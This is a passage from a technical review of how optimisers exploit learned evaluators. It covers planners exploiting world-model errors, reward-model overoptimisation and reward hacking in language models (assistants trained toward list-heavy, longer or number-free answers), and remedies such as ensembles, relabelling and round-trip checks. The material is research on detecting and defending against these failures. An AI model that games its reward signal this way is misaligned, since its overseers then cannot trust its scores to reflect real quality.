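$$\text{predicted} = \sum_j R(\hat s_j, a_j), \quad \hat s_{j+1} = \hat f(\hat s_j, a_j); \qquad \text{true} = \sum_j R(s_j, a_j), \quad s_{j+1} = f(s_j, a_j).$$

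Both scores use the same actions and reward rule, so any difference between them comes from the dynamics. The evaluator here is the learned dynamics model together with $R$. Researchers need neither human judges nor a gold model to measure the true objective, so they can measure it after every round of optimisation. They can also replace $\hat f$ with $f$ and see whether a failure disappears. The "real" environment is itself a computer program, so these tests don't cover the further gap between a simulator and a physical robot.

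### Training inside a learned game

*World Models* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018) gives an early demonstration, using a scenario from the video game Doom in which the player must dodge fireballs. The score is the number of time steps the player survives, up to 2,100, and an average above 750 counts as solving the task. Ha and Schmidhuber recorded 10,000 games of random play and trained networks to compress each frame and to predict both the next compressed frame and whether the player dies. They then trained a small controller entirely inside this learned game.

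In early experiments, the controller found ways of moving that stopped the monsters from firing, or that made fireballs vanish as they formed. No such moves exist in the real game. Ha and Schmidhuber give two reasons. The controller reached situations unlike those in the random games, where the predictions were wrong. It also received the predicting network's internal state as an input, which is like giving a player access to the game engine's memory. *AI Finds A Way* (2026), a retelling of the case, describes such an agent as one that "optimizes against the quirks of a neural network".

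Their remedy was to make the learned game more random. The network predicts a probability distribution for the next frame, and a setting called the temperature controls how much samples from that distribution vary.

| Temperature | Score in the learned game | Score in the real game |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

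Random play scores 210 in the real game, so the controllers with nearly perfect scores in the learned game had learned nothing useful. At a temperature of 0.1, they scored well without a clever exploit because the sampled frames never switched to the kind in which a monster fires. A controller survived whatever it did, so the scores gave training no basis for choosing between controllers.

At a temperature of 1.15, the learned game was harder than the real one, and a trick that depended on one precise sequence of predictions would often have failed there. The score in the real game was the highest of the five settings, although it varied widely between games, with a standard deviation of 556. Scores in the learned game fell steadily as the temperature rose, so Ha and Schmidhuber needed the real game to find this setting.

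### Expected and obtained reward

In *Learning Dynamics Models for Model Predictive Agents*, Lutter, Hasenclever and colleagues (2021) compared learned dynamics with the true simulator on five simulated systems. Their planner drew 200 to 500 action sequences near its current plan, scored them, and moved the plan towards the best ones. It repeated this 50 or 100 times per simulated second. They recorded the reward the planner predicted minus the reward it obtained.

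The planner rarely overestimated the reward when it used the true simulator, but it often did with learned dynamics. For four of the systems, the most common difference between predicted and obtained reward was still close to zero, and the obtained reward was only slightly lower than with the true simulator. For the fifth, a humanoid, the planner overestimated the reward at almost every step. It found sequences of actions that made the humanoid float in mid-air in the learned model, and no version of that model was good enough for planning.

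In another task, the planner had to swing a ball into a cup, and it often produced plans that relied on the ball passing through the bottom of the cup. When Lutter and colleagues gave the learned models ordinary action sequences, the models predicted that the ball would hit the cup. They predicted that it would pass through only for sequences found by the search. The bird classifier failed in the same way when guidance followed its gradient.

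A lower prediction error also didn't reliably mean better plans. Training the models to predict more steps ahead kept reducing their squared error, but beyond a certain training horizon the reward fell for some systems. For the ball and cup, only a coarse time step gave a high reward, although the squared error was about ten times as large as with finer steps. Lutter and colleagues explain that the ball's exact path after a bounce hardly matters for this task, as long as the model doesn't let the ball pass through the cup.

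Averaging the predicted reward over an ensemble of networks doubled the reward on the ball-and-cup task when the networks made deterministic predictions. Using more than five networks added little, and Lutter and colleagues concluded that ensembles aren't enough to prevent exploitation.

### Generating the whole trajectory at once

Plans found by powerful optimisers on learned dynamics often look more like adversarial examples than good trajectories, according to Janner, Du and colleagues (2022), in *Planning with Diffusion for Flexible Behavior Synthesis*. Their alternative was Diffuser, the trajectory planner that LoMAP later modified. Instead of attaching a planner to a dynamics model, they trained a diffusion model to generate complete trajectories, with states and actions together:

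$$x_0 = \begin{bmatrix} s_0 & s_1 & \cdots & s_H \\ a_0 & a_1 & \cdots & a_H \end{bmatrix}.$$

The network denoises all the columns at once. In each step, it adjusts each column using only nearby columns, which makes neighbouring parts of the trajectory consistent. Over many steps, the whole trajectory becomes coherent. In one test, a model trained only on straight paths joined pieces of them into V-shaped paths.

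To obtain high rewards, Janner and colleagues trained a second network to predict the total reward of a noisy trajectory. Planning then works as follows:

1. Start with a trajectory of pure noise.
2. At each denoising step, shift the trajectory along the gradient of the predicted reward.
3. Reset the first state to the robot's actual current state.
4. When denoising is complete, carry out the first action, observe the new state, and plan again.

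If the goal is known, as in a maze, the reward network is unnecessary. The sampler fixes the first and last states and fills in the rest.

In mazes, Diffuser averaged 119.5, where 100 is the score of a reference expert. MPPI, a conventional planner, averaged 16.2 even though it used the true dynamics. The reward in these mazes appears only at the goal, which can be hundreds of steps away, so exact predictions didn't help MPPI find it. On locomotion tasks, Diffuser averaged 77.5, close to the best competitor's 78.9. When Janner and colleagues used Diffuser only as a dynamics model inside planners such as MPPI, the results were no better than random. They attribute Diffuser's success to combining generation with planning, not to more accurate predictions.

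Diffuser can generate trajectories that no robot could follow. A conventional planner computes each state from the previous state and action, whereas Diffuser generates both states and actions and has only learned which ones usually occur together. Guidance can therefore raise the predicted reward by changing the states without changing the actions enough to reach them.

In a one-step example of this error, a robot starts at 0 and moves by $a$, which the base model draws uniformly between −1 and 1. The generated next position is $a + e$, where $e$ is a normal error with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.1, and the reward is that position. Tilting by $\exp(\lambda(a+e))$ shifts the average error to $0.01\lambda$, which keeps increasing as $\lambda$ grows, while the average action approaches its limit of 1.

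| Guidance strength λ | Average planned position | Average position reached |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.54 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 1.99 | 0.99 |

At $\lambda = 100$, half of the planned progress is impossible. The reward rule scores positions correctly and the tilting is exact, so all of the impossible progress comes from a small inconsistency in the base model. Once the actions are near their limit, guidance can increase little other than this inconsistency.

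Frequent replanning reduces the damage. The robot carries out only the first action of each plan, and the next plan starts from its true position. An impossible plan may still begin with a sensible action. In the example, the robot would still move in the right direction at nearly full speed.

### A longer search that loses solved problems

Replanning also makes it hard to tell how often a single search goes wrong. Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, measured this by carrying out the current plan after every round of a search. They used released latent world models, dynamics models that predict the features an image network would extract from future camera frames rather than the frames themselves. The search scores each plan by the distance between the predicted final features and those of an image of the goal, so lower scores are better.

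Their main planner was the cross-entropy method (CEM):

1. Draw 300 action sequences from a normal distribution.
2. Predict the cost of each one with the world model.
3. Fit a new normal distribution to the 30 sequences with the lowest cost.
4. Repeat for 30 iterations and return the mean of the last distribution.

In a task called Wall, an agent has to go through a door between two rooms. The share of the 148 problems solved rose to 0.56 after 11 iterations, then fell to 0.39 after 30 and 0.28 after 60. The predicted cost kept falling, while the cost measured in the simulator rose after iteration 11. The curves resemble the gold-model curves for language models, with iterations in place of divergence. The share solved fell much less in two other tasks, from 0.68 to 0.64 in Cube, where a robot arm moves a cube, and from 0.80 to 0.77 in TwoRoom, another navigation task.

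Tian and colleagues define a planner's adversarial rate as the share of problems that it solved at some iteration but failed with its final plan. They measured it for thirteen combinations of world model, task and planner. Some of these combinations used the planner MPPI, which averages all candidate plans with weights that rise exponentially as their cost falls.

| Planner and task | World model | Solved problems lost by the end | Adversarial rate |
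| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MPPI on Wall | DINO-WM | 75 of 111 | 68% |
| CEM on Wall | DINO-WM | 64 of 122 | 52% |
| CEM on Reacher | LeWM | 64 of 137 | 47% |
| MPPI on Wall | JEPA-WM | 35 of 110 | 32% |
| MPPI on Cube | LeWM | 25 of 151 | 17% |
| CEM on Cube | LeWM | 25 of 152 | 16% |
| CEM on Wall | JEPA-WM | 15 of 104 | 14% |
| CEM on PushT | LeWM | 15 of 178 | 8% |
| CEM on TwoRoom | LeWM | 12 of 165 | 7% |
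| MPPI on TwoRoom | LeWM | 13 of 185 | 7% |
| CEM on PushT | JEPA-WM | 3 of 48 | 6% |
| CEM on PushT | DINO-WM | 0 of 46 | 0% |
| CEM on PointMaze | DINO-WM | 0 of 50 | 0% |

With longer search, seven of the 13 combinations lost between 14% and 68% of the problems they had solved, and the other six lost at most 8%.

The 52% loss rate makes the decline look larger than the success curve does. In the main Wall experiment, CEM solved 122 problems at some iteration, but never more than about 83 at the same one. The rate counts a problem as lost even if a plan succeeded only briefly and then failed for the rest of the search. The number of solved problems fell from about 83 at the best iteration to 58 at the last, a loss of 30%. But chance fluctuations wouldn't explain why the model assigned lower predicted costs to the failing plans. It did so in all 61 Wall problems and 21 Cube problems where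 Tian and colleagues could compare a failing final plan with an earlier successful one.

To see how the search reached these plans, they carried out 50 candidates from a single iteration on Wall and compared predicted with true costs. On average, 85% of a difference in predicted cost between two candidates was real at iteration 10, but only 44% was at iteration 20. This fits the formula for value plus error, where the real share of a score difference falls when true values vary less but errors don't. As the search narrows, its candidates presumably become more alike in true cost, so the choice between them depends more on model error. But even at 44%, the plans would still improve slowly if the errors were independent of true cost. To explain the observed decline, the errors would have to depend on true cost, for example if some plans' predicted cost falls because their true cost rises.

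Some failing plans used larger actions than any in the training data. Limiting every action to the range in that data raised success on Wall from 0.39 to 0.52. On Cube, it left the adversarial rate at 16% and slightly lowered success. Only 3% of Cube actions had been outside the range, and the failing plans there combined ordinary actions into sequences that the model mispredicted.

### Why the prediction doesn't give the failure away

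A planner could discard failing plans if something in the model's prediction distinguished them from successful ones. Tian and colleagues tested several such signals on problems that CEM had already solved at an earlier iteration. They measured each signal by its AUROC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen failing plan as more likely to fail than a randomly chosen successful one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

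| Signal | Wall | Cube |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Predicted cost | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| Distance of the last predicted state from the training data | 0.47 | 0.46 |
| Best of several other novelty scores | 0.56 | 0.63 |

Distance from the training data failed as a signal because the search favours predictions that end near the goal, and the goal is an ordinary state. The predicted end was as close to the training data as a real frame would be in 95% of the failing plans in Cube and in all but one on Wall. A novelty score can be used to detect predictions that look strange, but these looked normal despite being false. Signals based on the planned actions did a little better on Wall, at 0.61 and 0.63, but reached at most 0.56 in Cube.

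### The round-trip check

Each planned action should also match the change of state that the model predicts for it. Tian and colleagues test this with what they call the round-trip check. They train a small network on real recorded frames to infer the actions from two consecutive states. During planning, the network infers actions from the predicted states, and the planner penalises any difference from the planned actions.

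These world models predict only one state for every block of five actions. Moving 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 takes an agent to the same place as moving 2, 0, 0, 1, 2, so the states before and after a block determine only the sum of the actions, not each action. In TwoRoom, a network trained to infer the sum explained 96% of the variation in that sum, while a network trained to infer the individual actions did no better than always predicting their average. Penalising differences in individual actions would therefore also penalise good plans, however accurate the network was.

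Let $\hat z_j$ be the predicted state before block $j$, $u_j$ the planned sum of its actions, $g$ the inferring network and $H$ the number of blocks. The mismatch of a plan is

$$m = \frac{1}{H}\sum_{j=0}^{H-1} \lVert g(\hat z_j, \hat z_{j+1}) - u_j \rVert^2,$$

and the planner minimises

$$\hat c + \beta\,\frac{\sigma(\hat c)}{\sigma(m)}\,m$$

instead of the predicted cost $\hat c$. The two standard deviations, taken over the candidates in the current iteration, put cost and mismatch on the same scale. The check doesn't have to recognise a bad plan on its own. It only has to give the bad plan a penalty that exceeds the good plan's by more than the model's mistaken preference.

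The next table compares the success of the final plan with and without the check, when the agent carries it out without replanning.

| Search | Wall | Cube | TwoRoom |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CEM, 30 iterations | 0.39 | 0.64 | 0.77 |
| CEM, stopped at its best iteration | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.80 |
| Round-trip check, 30 iterations | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.81 |
| CEM, 60 iterations | 0.28 | 0.64 | 0.75 |
| Round-trip check, 60 iterations | 0.65 | 0.82 | 0.80 |

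On Wall, the check nearly doubled the success rate and reduced the adversarial rate from 52% to 10%. Checking single actions instead of sums gave a success rate of 0.64, and penalising disagreement among five world models gave 0.61. The check added at most 3.1% to planning time. It helped most for MPPI on Wall with the world model JEPA-WM, raising the success rate from 0.56 to 0.94.

The table also shows that success on Wall with the check fell from 0.76 to 0.65 when the search ran for 60 iterations instead of 30, a limit that Tian and colleagues don't discuss. The inferring network is a learned model too, and a longer search can probably find plans that satisfy both it and the world model but still fail in the real simulator.

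For planners with a low adversarial rate, the check didn't significantly improve success and sometimes lowered it, as on PushT with JEPA-WM, where it fell from 0.67 to 0.52. Tian and colleagues advise against using the check on such planners. But identifying them requires carrying out plans in the true simulator. So does choosing $\beta$, for which they used about 50 separate problems per task. The check also helped little on Reacher, where success rose from 0.37 to 0.41. The actions there are forces on the joints of an arm, and their sum doesn't determine the movement as simply as it does for an agent walking through a room.

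With replanning, the benefit was smaller on all three main tasks. Success rose from 0.70 to 0.81 on Cube, but only from 0.88 to 0.89 on Wall and from 0.85 to 0.87 on TwoRoom. The standard procedure for Wall already stops each search after 10 iterations, just before the decline.

### The mislabelled data behind the largest decline

Tian and colleagues traced the failures on Wall to an error in the released training data. In the recorded frames, the agent moves two units for each unit of action, but the stored positions change by only one. The world model learned both rates, so it predicted only half the true change in position for each action. The failing plans used actions that were too large. The model's loss on held-out data looked normal because that data contained the same error.

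They then briefly retrained the world model on corrected positions. Without any check, CEM's success rate rose from 0.39 to 0.82, and its adversarial rate fell from 52% to 5%. The same retraining with the original labels hardly helped, reaching 0.42 on a subset of 50 problems, compared with 0.84 for the corrected labels. Wrong labels therefore caused most of the best-known decline in the paper. The check recovered most of the loss without anyone having to know about the labelling error, probably because its network learned from frames how far actions actually move the agent.

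Errors from a faulty dataset still count as evaluator errors, and the search exploited them on Wall. But the size of the decline there is a poor estimate of what to expect from a correctly labelled dataset. Cube may be more representative, since Tian and colleagues report no labelling error there. It lost four percentage points between the best and last iterations.

### What carries over to guided sampling

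Unlike guided diffusion, CEM has no model of which action sequences are realistic. It starts from a plain normal distribution over actions, and each iteration continues from where the last one stopped. If the cost falls linearly in one direction, keeping the best 10% of normally distributed candidates moves the mean by about 1.75 standard deviations and shrinks the spread to 41% of its previous value. After 30 iterations, the KL divergence from the starting distribution is about 31 nats, mostly because the distribution has become so narrow. Drawing the same total of 9,000 candidates at once and keeping the best one gives a divergence of only about 8 nats.

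Guided sampling at a fixed strength $\lambda$ has a fixed target, and extra denoising steps only approximate it more closely. Running more CEM iterations is therefore like raising $\lambda$, so the decline between iterations 11 and 30 isn't evidence that longer denoising harms samples. The base model also restrains guided sampling by making unusual combinations of ordinary actions unlikely, which limits on single actions can't do.

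That restraint can fail. Jeon, Min and Park (2025), in *Tree-Guided Diffusion Planner*, analyse an objective with a narrow peak inside the subspace that contains the data and a broader peak outside it. They prove that, under certain assumptions, gradient guidance that starts from pure noise ends at the outside peak. If it starts from an unguided sample with some noise added, it reaches the inside peak.

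They also tested maze plans that had to pass a piece of gold on the way to the goal. The best guidance strength varied between tasks, even in the same maze, depending on how far the gold lay from the usual route. On the tasks with a fixed goal, Guided Diffuser averaged 6.8, compared with 21.1 for drawing several trajectories and keeping the one with the best score. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of selection, because the two methods also measured distance to the gold differently. Guidance used the gradient of the summed distance between the gold and every point on the path, which pulls the whole path towards the gold. Selection used the distance from the gold to the nearest point on the path, which is what the task required.

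Both methods select for the evaluator's errors, and Tian and colleagues' test would be easy to apply to guided sampling. One would generate plans at several guidance strengths, carry them all out, and count the problems solved at a low strength but not at a high one. A round-trip check is also possible, since Diffuser's trajectories contain both states and actions. In the one-step example, the mismatch would be exactly the error $e$ that guidance inflates. Tian and colleagues tried the round-trip check only on planners that search over actions, so its value for guided sampling is unknown.

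### When exact dynamics make the result worse

Correcting the dynamics repaired the planner on Wall, but it had the opposite effect in experiments by Sims, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They studied methods that use a learned dynamics model to train a policy, a network that chooses an action in each state. Training starts from recorded states, lets the policy act in the learned model, and adds the results to the training data. The simulated runs are kept short, at one to five steps in these experiments, because prediction errors accumulate. Existing methods also apply a penalty wherever the learned dynamics are uncertain.

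Sims and colleagues replaced the learned dynamics with the true simulator and kept the rest of the procedure. The table gives scores for recordings from a mixture of mediocre and expert controllers. MOBILE was the leading existing method, and Sims and colleagues introduced RAVL.

| Simulated robot | MOBILE, learned dynamics | MOBILE, true dynamics | RAVL, true dynamics |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
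| HalfCheetah | 108 | 85 | 109 |
| Hopper | 113 | 6 | 107 |
| Walker2d | 115 | 8 | 104 |

With the true dynamics, MOBILE's score changed by 3% or less on two other sets of HalfCheetah recordings, but its Walker2d score fell below 10 on all three sets of recordings.

The failure comes from a second learned evaluator. Since the simulated runs are so short, a network $Q$ has to estimate the reward that would follow after they end. Training repeatedly applies the update

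$$Q(s_j, a_j) \leftarrow R(s_j, a_j) + \gamma\,Q(s_{j+1}, a_{j+1}),$$

where $\gamma$, here 0.99, slightly discounts later rewards. Some states can only be reached in the last step of a run, whatever the policy does. They appear on the right of the update but never on the left, so training uses their values without ever correcting them. Sims and colleagues call these edge-of-reach states. If $Q$ is too high there by some amount, 95% of that amount reaches estimates five steps earlier. The policy then favours actions that lead towards the most overrated of these states, which spreads the error further.

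They confirmed this in a small example in which a point moves around a plane under exact dynamics. The task lasted 30 steps, but the simulated runs stopped after 10. The estimated values grew without limit, and the policy ignored the reward and headed for an arbitrary edge-of-reach state. Supplying the correct values for only the edge-of-reach states, which were 0.4% of the states visited in training, solved the problem.

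Errors in the learned dynamics couldn't have produced the $Q$ values seen on the robot tasks either. Without a penalty, $Q$ rose above $10^{10}$, which would require rewards of about $10^8$ per step, but rewards in the learned model stayed below 10 and were no higher than the true ones. For Walker2d, both averaged 3.96.

RAVL trains at least ten $Q$ networks and uses their lowest estimate in each update. The estimates differ most for states the networks were not trained on, so the minimum is pessimistic there. With learned dynamics, RAVL performed about as well as the best existing methods, even though it does not penalise uncertain dynamics.

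Replacing the learned model with the true dynamics also removed the uncertainty penalty, since the true dynamics have no uncertainty, so the experiment doesn't prove that more accurate dynamics are harmful in themselves. Sims and colleagues argue that the penalty had accidentally compensated for errors in $Q$, because uncertain dynamics and edge-of-reach states both tend to occur far from the recordings. Their evidence for this link is moderate, with a correlation of between 0.27 and 0.49 between one such penalty and the disagreement among the $Q$ networks.

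The result shows that planning with learned dynamics can fail for reasons other than errors in the dynamics. Sims and colleagues still regard dynamics error as a separate problem, but think it matters little on these benchmarks because the learned models are accurate over short runs. Edge-of-reach states can't explain the failures on Wall, because the planners there use no $Q$ network and score a plan by its predicted final state. Correcting the dynamics removed nearly all of those failures.

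## Why the evaluator is hard to repair

Tian and colleagues could repair the Wall model because they had found the faulty labels and knew the right ones. More often the existing labels are correct, but none of them cover the region where the search ends up.

Suppose that two candidate objectives, $r$ and $r'$, make identical predictions for every example in the data $D$. Bayes' rule gives their relative probability after training:

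$$\frac{P(r \mid D)}{P(r' \mid D)} = \frac{P(D \mid r)}{P(D \mid r')}\cdot\frac{P(r)}{P(r')} = \frac{P(r)}{P(r')}.$$

In the earlier design example, the evaluator $x_1 + 0.5x_2$ and the true objective $x_1 - 5x_2^2$ agreed on every design with $x_2 = 0$. Data from that axis therefore cancel out of the ratio, and a million more such designs would not change it. Only a measurement off the axis or an outside assumption about which objectives are plausible can separate the two. In a neural network, the architecture, the initial weights and any pretraining supply such an assumption, whether or not anyone chose it.

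### Equally accurate, differently wrong

In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) tested how much these arbitrary factors matter. They pretrained five copies of a language model from scratch, differing only in the random seed, and fine-tuned each copy five times on the same human preferences, producing 25 evaluators for each task and model size. On held-out summaries, the largest evaluators picked the summary people preferred 71.4% of the time, with a standard deviation of only 0.8 percentage points between evaluators.

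Two evaluators from different pretrainings chose different winners from the same 16 candidates more than half the time. Some of these disagreements must be over near-ties, and evaluators with 71% accuracy can often disagree on ordinary samples too. The winners' scores are stronger evidence that evaluators from different pretrainings differ. Evaluators from other pretrainings scored an evaluator's winners much lower than it did, while evaluators from the same pretraining gave scores closer to its own. The gap persisted at 3 billion parameters. When reinforcement learning optimised summaries against one evaluator, agreement between the evaluators fell further, especially with a weak KL penalty.

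### What an ensemble corrects

Combining several evaluators should help if they err differently. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) repeats the gold-model experiment of Gao and colleagues with five evaluators that differ only in their random seeds. It compares three ways of combining their scores: the average, the lowest score, and the average minus a multiple of their variance. Some runs reverse a quarter of the training labels to imitate disagreement between human raters.

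With best-of-$n$ up to $n = 12{,}500$, ensembles raised the final gold score by up to about 30% over the average single evaluator, and by up to about 75% with the noisy labels. The lowest-score and variance rules showed no over-optimisation. The plain average over-optimised when the labels were noisy, because one member's large overestimate can still raise the average.

Under reinforcement learning, the two cautious rules reduced over-optimisation, and adding a small KL penalty eliminated it. Eliminating it with a single evaluator required a penalty 20 times as large, which noticeably lowered the gold score.

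Eisenstein and colleagues used human preferences instead of a gold model's labels and were less hopeful, concluding that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate" reward hacking. Their table of win rates for best-of-$n$ summaries against the unsteered model's summaries shows that ensembles helped modestly.

| Evaluator | Win rate |
| --- | --- |
| Single | 85.3% |
| Five, same pretraining | 87.3% |
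| Five, different pretrainings | 90% |

The judge here was a larger evaluator trained on the same preference data. The ensembles also scored better when the judge was a language model that had not been trained on those data, but its scores showed more over-optimisation under reinforcement learning.

Combining evaluators into an ensemble left some faults uncorrected. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained an assistant against an ensemble, the share of answers written as lists rose to about 50%, although lists made up only about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the preference data. In a second task, summaries doubled in length. In a third, where the evaluators scored factual accuracy, summaries became short and omitted most of their numbers, which reduced the chance of getting a number wrong. In each case the individual evaluators pushed the outputs in the same direction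 as the ensemble, so disagreement among them did not reveal the fault.

### Why the members agree on mistakes

The members of an ensemble learn from the same labels, and often start from the same pretrained network. If longer summaries won slightly more often in the data, all the members can extrapolate that trend too far. Eisenstein and colleagues add that ensembles tend to measure uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad answers but to understate it far from the data, which is where optimisation moves samples.

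A search that can move in enough directions can exploit the members' errors even when they are independent. Suppose there are $D$ directions without any data, and that member $j$ extrapolates along them with arbitrary slopes $c_j$, so that moving by $u$ changes its score by $c_j \cdot u$. With one such direction, the lowest-score rule works well because the lowest score falls whichever way the search moves, unless all the members slope the same way. For five members with random signs, the chance of that is 1 in 16.

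With at least as many directions as members, the equations

$$c_1 \cdot u = c_2 \cdot u = \dots = c_J \cdot u = 1$$

almost always have a solution. Along that $u$ all the members' scores rise by the same amount, so the lowest score equals the average and the variance penalty is zero. For 1,000 directions and standard normal slopes, the steepest false gain is about 32 per unit of distance for a single member and still about 14 in the direction where five members agree. Real evaluators aren't linear, and a base model or KL penalty limits how far the search can move. But the example shows why gradient methods can be harder on an ensemble than best-of-$n$, which only compares samples that the base model happened to produce.

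For best-of-$n$, the correlation between errors does most of the work. If each of $J$ members has an error with variance $\sigma^2$, and the average correlation between two errors is $\rho$, the variance of the average error is

$$\sigma^2\left(\frac{1}{J} + \frac{J-1}{J}\,\rho\right).$$

If the members' errors are uncorrelated ($\rho = 0$), the variance of an ensemble's average error approaches zero as members are added. At $\rho = 0.5$, it never falls below half of $\sigma^2$, the variance of a single member's error, so even an unlimited number of members is no better than two independent ones. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, estimate that four of the evaluators they tested were equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones. That implies a correlation of about 0.56. If the correlation stayed the same as more members were added, the ensemble would never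 be equivalent to more than about 1.8 independent evaluators.

They also prove that, if the average error has tails no heavier than a normal distribution's, the best of $K$ candidates is overrated by at most $\sqrt{2v\log K}$ on average, apart from any constant offset for the prompt. Here $v$ is a variance-like bound on the average error. Going from one member to the equivalent of 1.5 lowers this limit by only 18%.

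In a test on school mathematics problems, a small language model wrote 32 answers to each of 120 problems. At least one answer was right for 37% of the problems, but choosing the answer with the highest average score from five evaluators gave a right one for only 10%. Using five evaluators was 2.8 percentage points more accurate than using one, averaged over every choice of the single evaluator, and it overrated the chosen answers less. None of the five other ways of choosing or combining evaluators was measurably more accurate than the plain average. Only 3% of the model's answers were right, so these differences rest on very few problems.

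The same paper applies the identification argument to the ensemble. Let $h$ be any function that averages to zero over the candidates. Adding $h$ to each candidate's true quality and subtracting it from every member's error changes neither the scores nor the disagreements between members. So no analysis of the scores alone can reveal an error that all the members share.

More sophisticated measures of uncertainty have the same problem. *RewardUQ* (2026) compared the accuracy and calibration of several common ones, including ensembles and Bayesian approximations. Model size and the choice of starting network mattered most, and the paper concludes that most earlier work would have benefited from starting with a network already tuned to score answers. A better starting network can reduce errors, but when every ensemble member starts from the same one, they all inherit its errors.

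### Labelling the steered samples

A measurement where the search ends up does separate the candidates that the old data could not. One round of this repair works as follows:

1. Steer the base model with the current evaluator.
2. Measure the true objective on some of the steered samples.
3. Refit the evaluator with the new labels.
4. Steer the base model again with the refitted evaluator.

The one-dimensional example from the first section shows how useful such labels are. The base model was $N(0,1)$, the evaluator $x$ and the true objective $x - 0.1x^2$. Suppose each measurement has a random error with standard deviation 1. A hundred measured samples from the base model estimate the coefficient of the missing quadratic term, $-0.1$, with a standard error of 0.07, so the term is barely detectable. At $\lambda = 5$ the steered samples lie around 5, where the evaluator predicts 5 but the true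 value is 2.5, so a handful of labels there would reveal the error.

Refitting can still go wrong. Let the evaluator remain a straight line, fitted each time to plenty of labels from the latest round only. If those samples have mean $m$, the fitted slope is $1 - 0.2m$, so the next round's samples have mean

$$m_{\text{new}} = \lambda\,(1 - 0.2\,m).$$

| Round | Mean at λ = 3 | Mean at λ = 5 | Mean at λ = 10 |
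| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 3 | 5 | 10 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 0 | −10 |
| 3 | 2.3 | 5 | 30 |
| 4 | 1.6 | 0 | −50 |

Below $\lambda = 5$ the loop settles at $\lambda/(1 + 0.2\lambda)$, the mean that a perfect evaluator would give. At 5 it alternates forever, and above 5 it diverges because each refit replaces the last error with a larger one in the opposite direction. Moving the slope only halfway towards each new fit makes the loop converge at $\lambda = 10$. The mean then settles at 3.3, where the true gain is 2.2, compared with zero before the repair. Keeping the old labels in the training set can also stabilise the loop, and an evaluator flexible enough to represent the curve would need far fewer rounds.

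Once the loop settles, it has repaired the evaluator for only one guidance strength. The fitted line is right on average where the samples now lie but still wrong further out. Raising $\lambda$ later moves the samples further out, so it requires new labels.

For a fixed pool of designs, the loop is simpler. The experimenter measures the design with the highest score, replaces its score with the measured value, and repeats until the top design has already been measured. This always ends because the pool is finite. If the measurements are exact, the result is the best design in the pool unless the evaluator underrates a better one. The loop corrects overrated designs when they reach the top, but it can miss underrated ones, and a conservative evaluator makes this problem worse.

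The number of measurements needed to repair an evaluator depends on whether its errors have a pattern. The evaluator described earlier gives a large bonus to one random sample in 10,000, so a pool of a million contains about 100 such samples. The designer wastes about 100 measurements on them before reaching a design that deserves its score. The next pool contains about 100 new ones, and nothing learned from the first pool helps to find them. An evaluator that overrates long summaries, by contrast, might need only a few dozen labels to correct. If each measurement takes a week in a laboratory, this difference decides whether the loop is practical. Labelling more ordinary samples instead would also take a lot of data, given the fourth-power law for the data needed to double the gain.

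Autofocusing, a method from 2020, refits the evaluator without new labels by giving more weight to old measurements that are more typical of the current steered samples. This directs the evaluator's capacity towards those samples but adds no data. In the one-dimensional example, 1,000 measurements from the base model have an effective sample size of about $1{,}000\,e^{-\lambda^2}$ after reweighting, which is 18 at $\lambda = 2$ and less than one at $\lambda = 3$.

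It would also help to know which samples to label. One option is to choose those on which an ensemble disagrees, and *RewardUQ* lists a number of papers that use uncertainty in this way to reduce the number of labels needed. But Afrin and Shihab cite a 2022 study of language evaluators by Gleave and Irving in which this did no better than choosing at random. One possible explanation is that when the ensemble's members share an error, they don't disagree, so the sample isn't chosen. Afrin and Shihab ran a pilot, but its three training runs were too few to settle the question. Coste and colleagues leave open whether their gains from ensembles would persist if the evaluator were repeatedly retrained on fresh labels.

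### Training on attacks

Adversarial training is a way to find and correct the evaluator's errors deliberately. It usually involves changing each training example by at most a small distance $\epsilon$, in whichever way most increases the evaluator's error, and then training the evaluator on the changed example with the original label. This assumes that the change doesn't affect the example's true value.

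Where the assumption holds, the method addresses the problem directly. In the two-coordinate example, it would flatten the false slope of 0.5 in $x_2$, so gradient ascent would no longer leave the axis. The same effect also explains why the robust classifier in the tests by Shen and colleagues had gradients that resembled birds.

The protection extends only as far as $\epsilon$, however, and many small guidance steps can carry a sample further than that. The assumption that small changes leave the label unchanged also fails for some of the objects people most want to design. Changing one amino acid can ruin a protein, and an evaluator trained to ignore all small changes would miss this. The designer can measure the attacked designs instead of reusing the old labels, but adversarial training then becomes another relabelling loop, with the same drawbacks.

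Repairs aimed at a known fault can work very well. *One Bias After Another* (2026) studies evaluators that score answers lower for expressing uncertainty, even when the answer is wrong and some doubt would improve it. The average penalty ranged from 9 to 31 percentage points across five evaluators, and suppressing the bias brought it to between −4 and 2. On one set of mathematics questions, four of the five originally scored a wrong answer higher when it expressed uncertainty than when it was confident less than 6% of the time. After the repair, all four did so more than half the time.

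A fault in the evaluator has to be found before it can be corrected. By the Good–Turing rule, the chance that the next successful attack reveals a new fault is roughly the number of faults seen exactly once divided by the number of successful attacks so far. If 100 successful attacks include 20 faults that each turned up only once, that chance is about one in five. The estimate holds only while the method of attack stays the same, because a stronger optimiser or a higher guidance strength can lead the search to different faults.

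### When the uncertainty is wrong too

These repairs would matter less if the sampler treated the score as an uncertain estimate and discounted it accordingly. Arbital's *Goodhart's Curse*, an online article on aligning AI systems with human values, explains the benefits and limits of this approach. Eliezer Yudkowsky coined the name, which combines Goodhart's law with the "optimizer's curse", another name for the overrating of top scorers.

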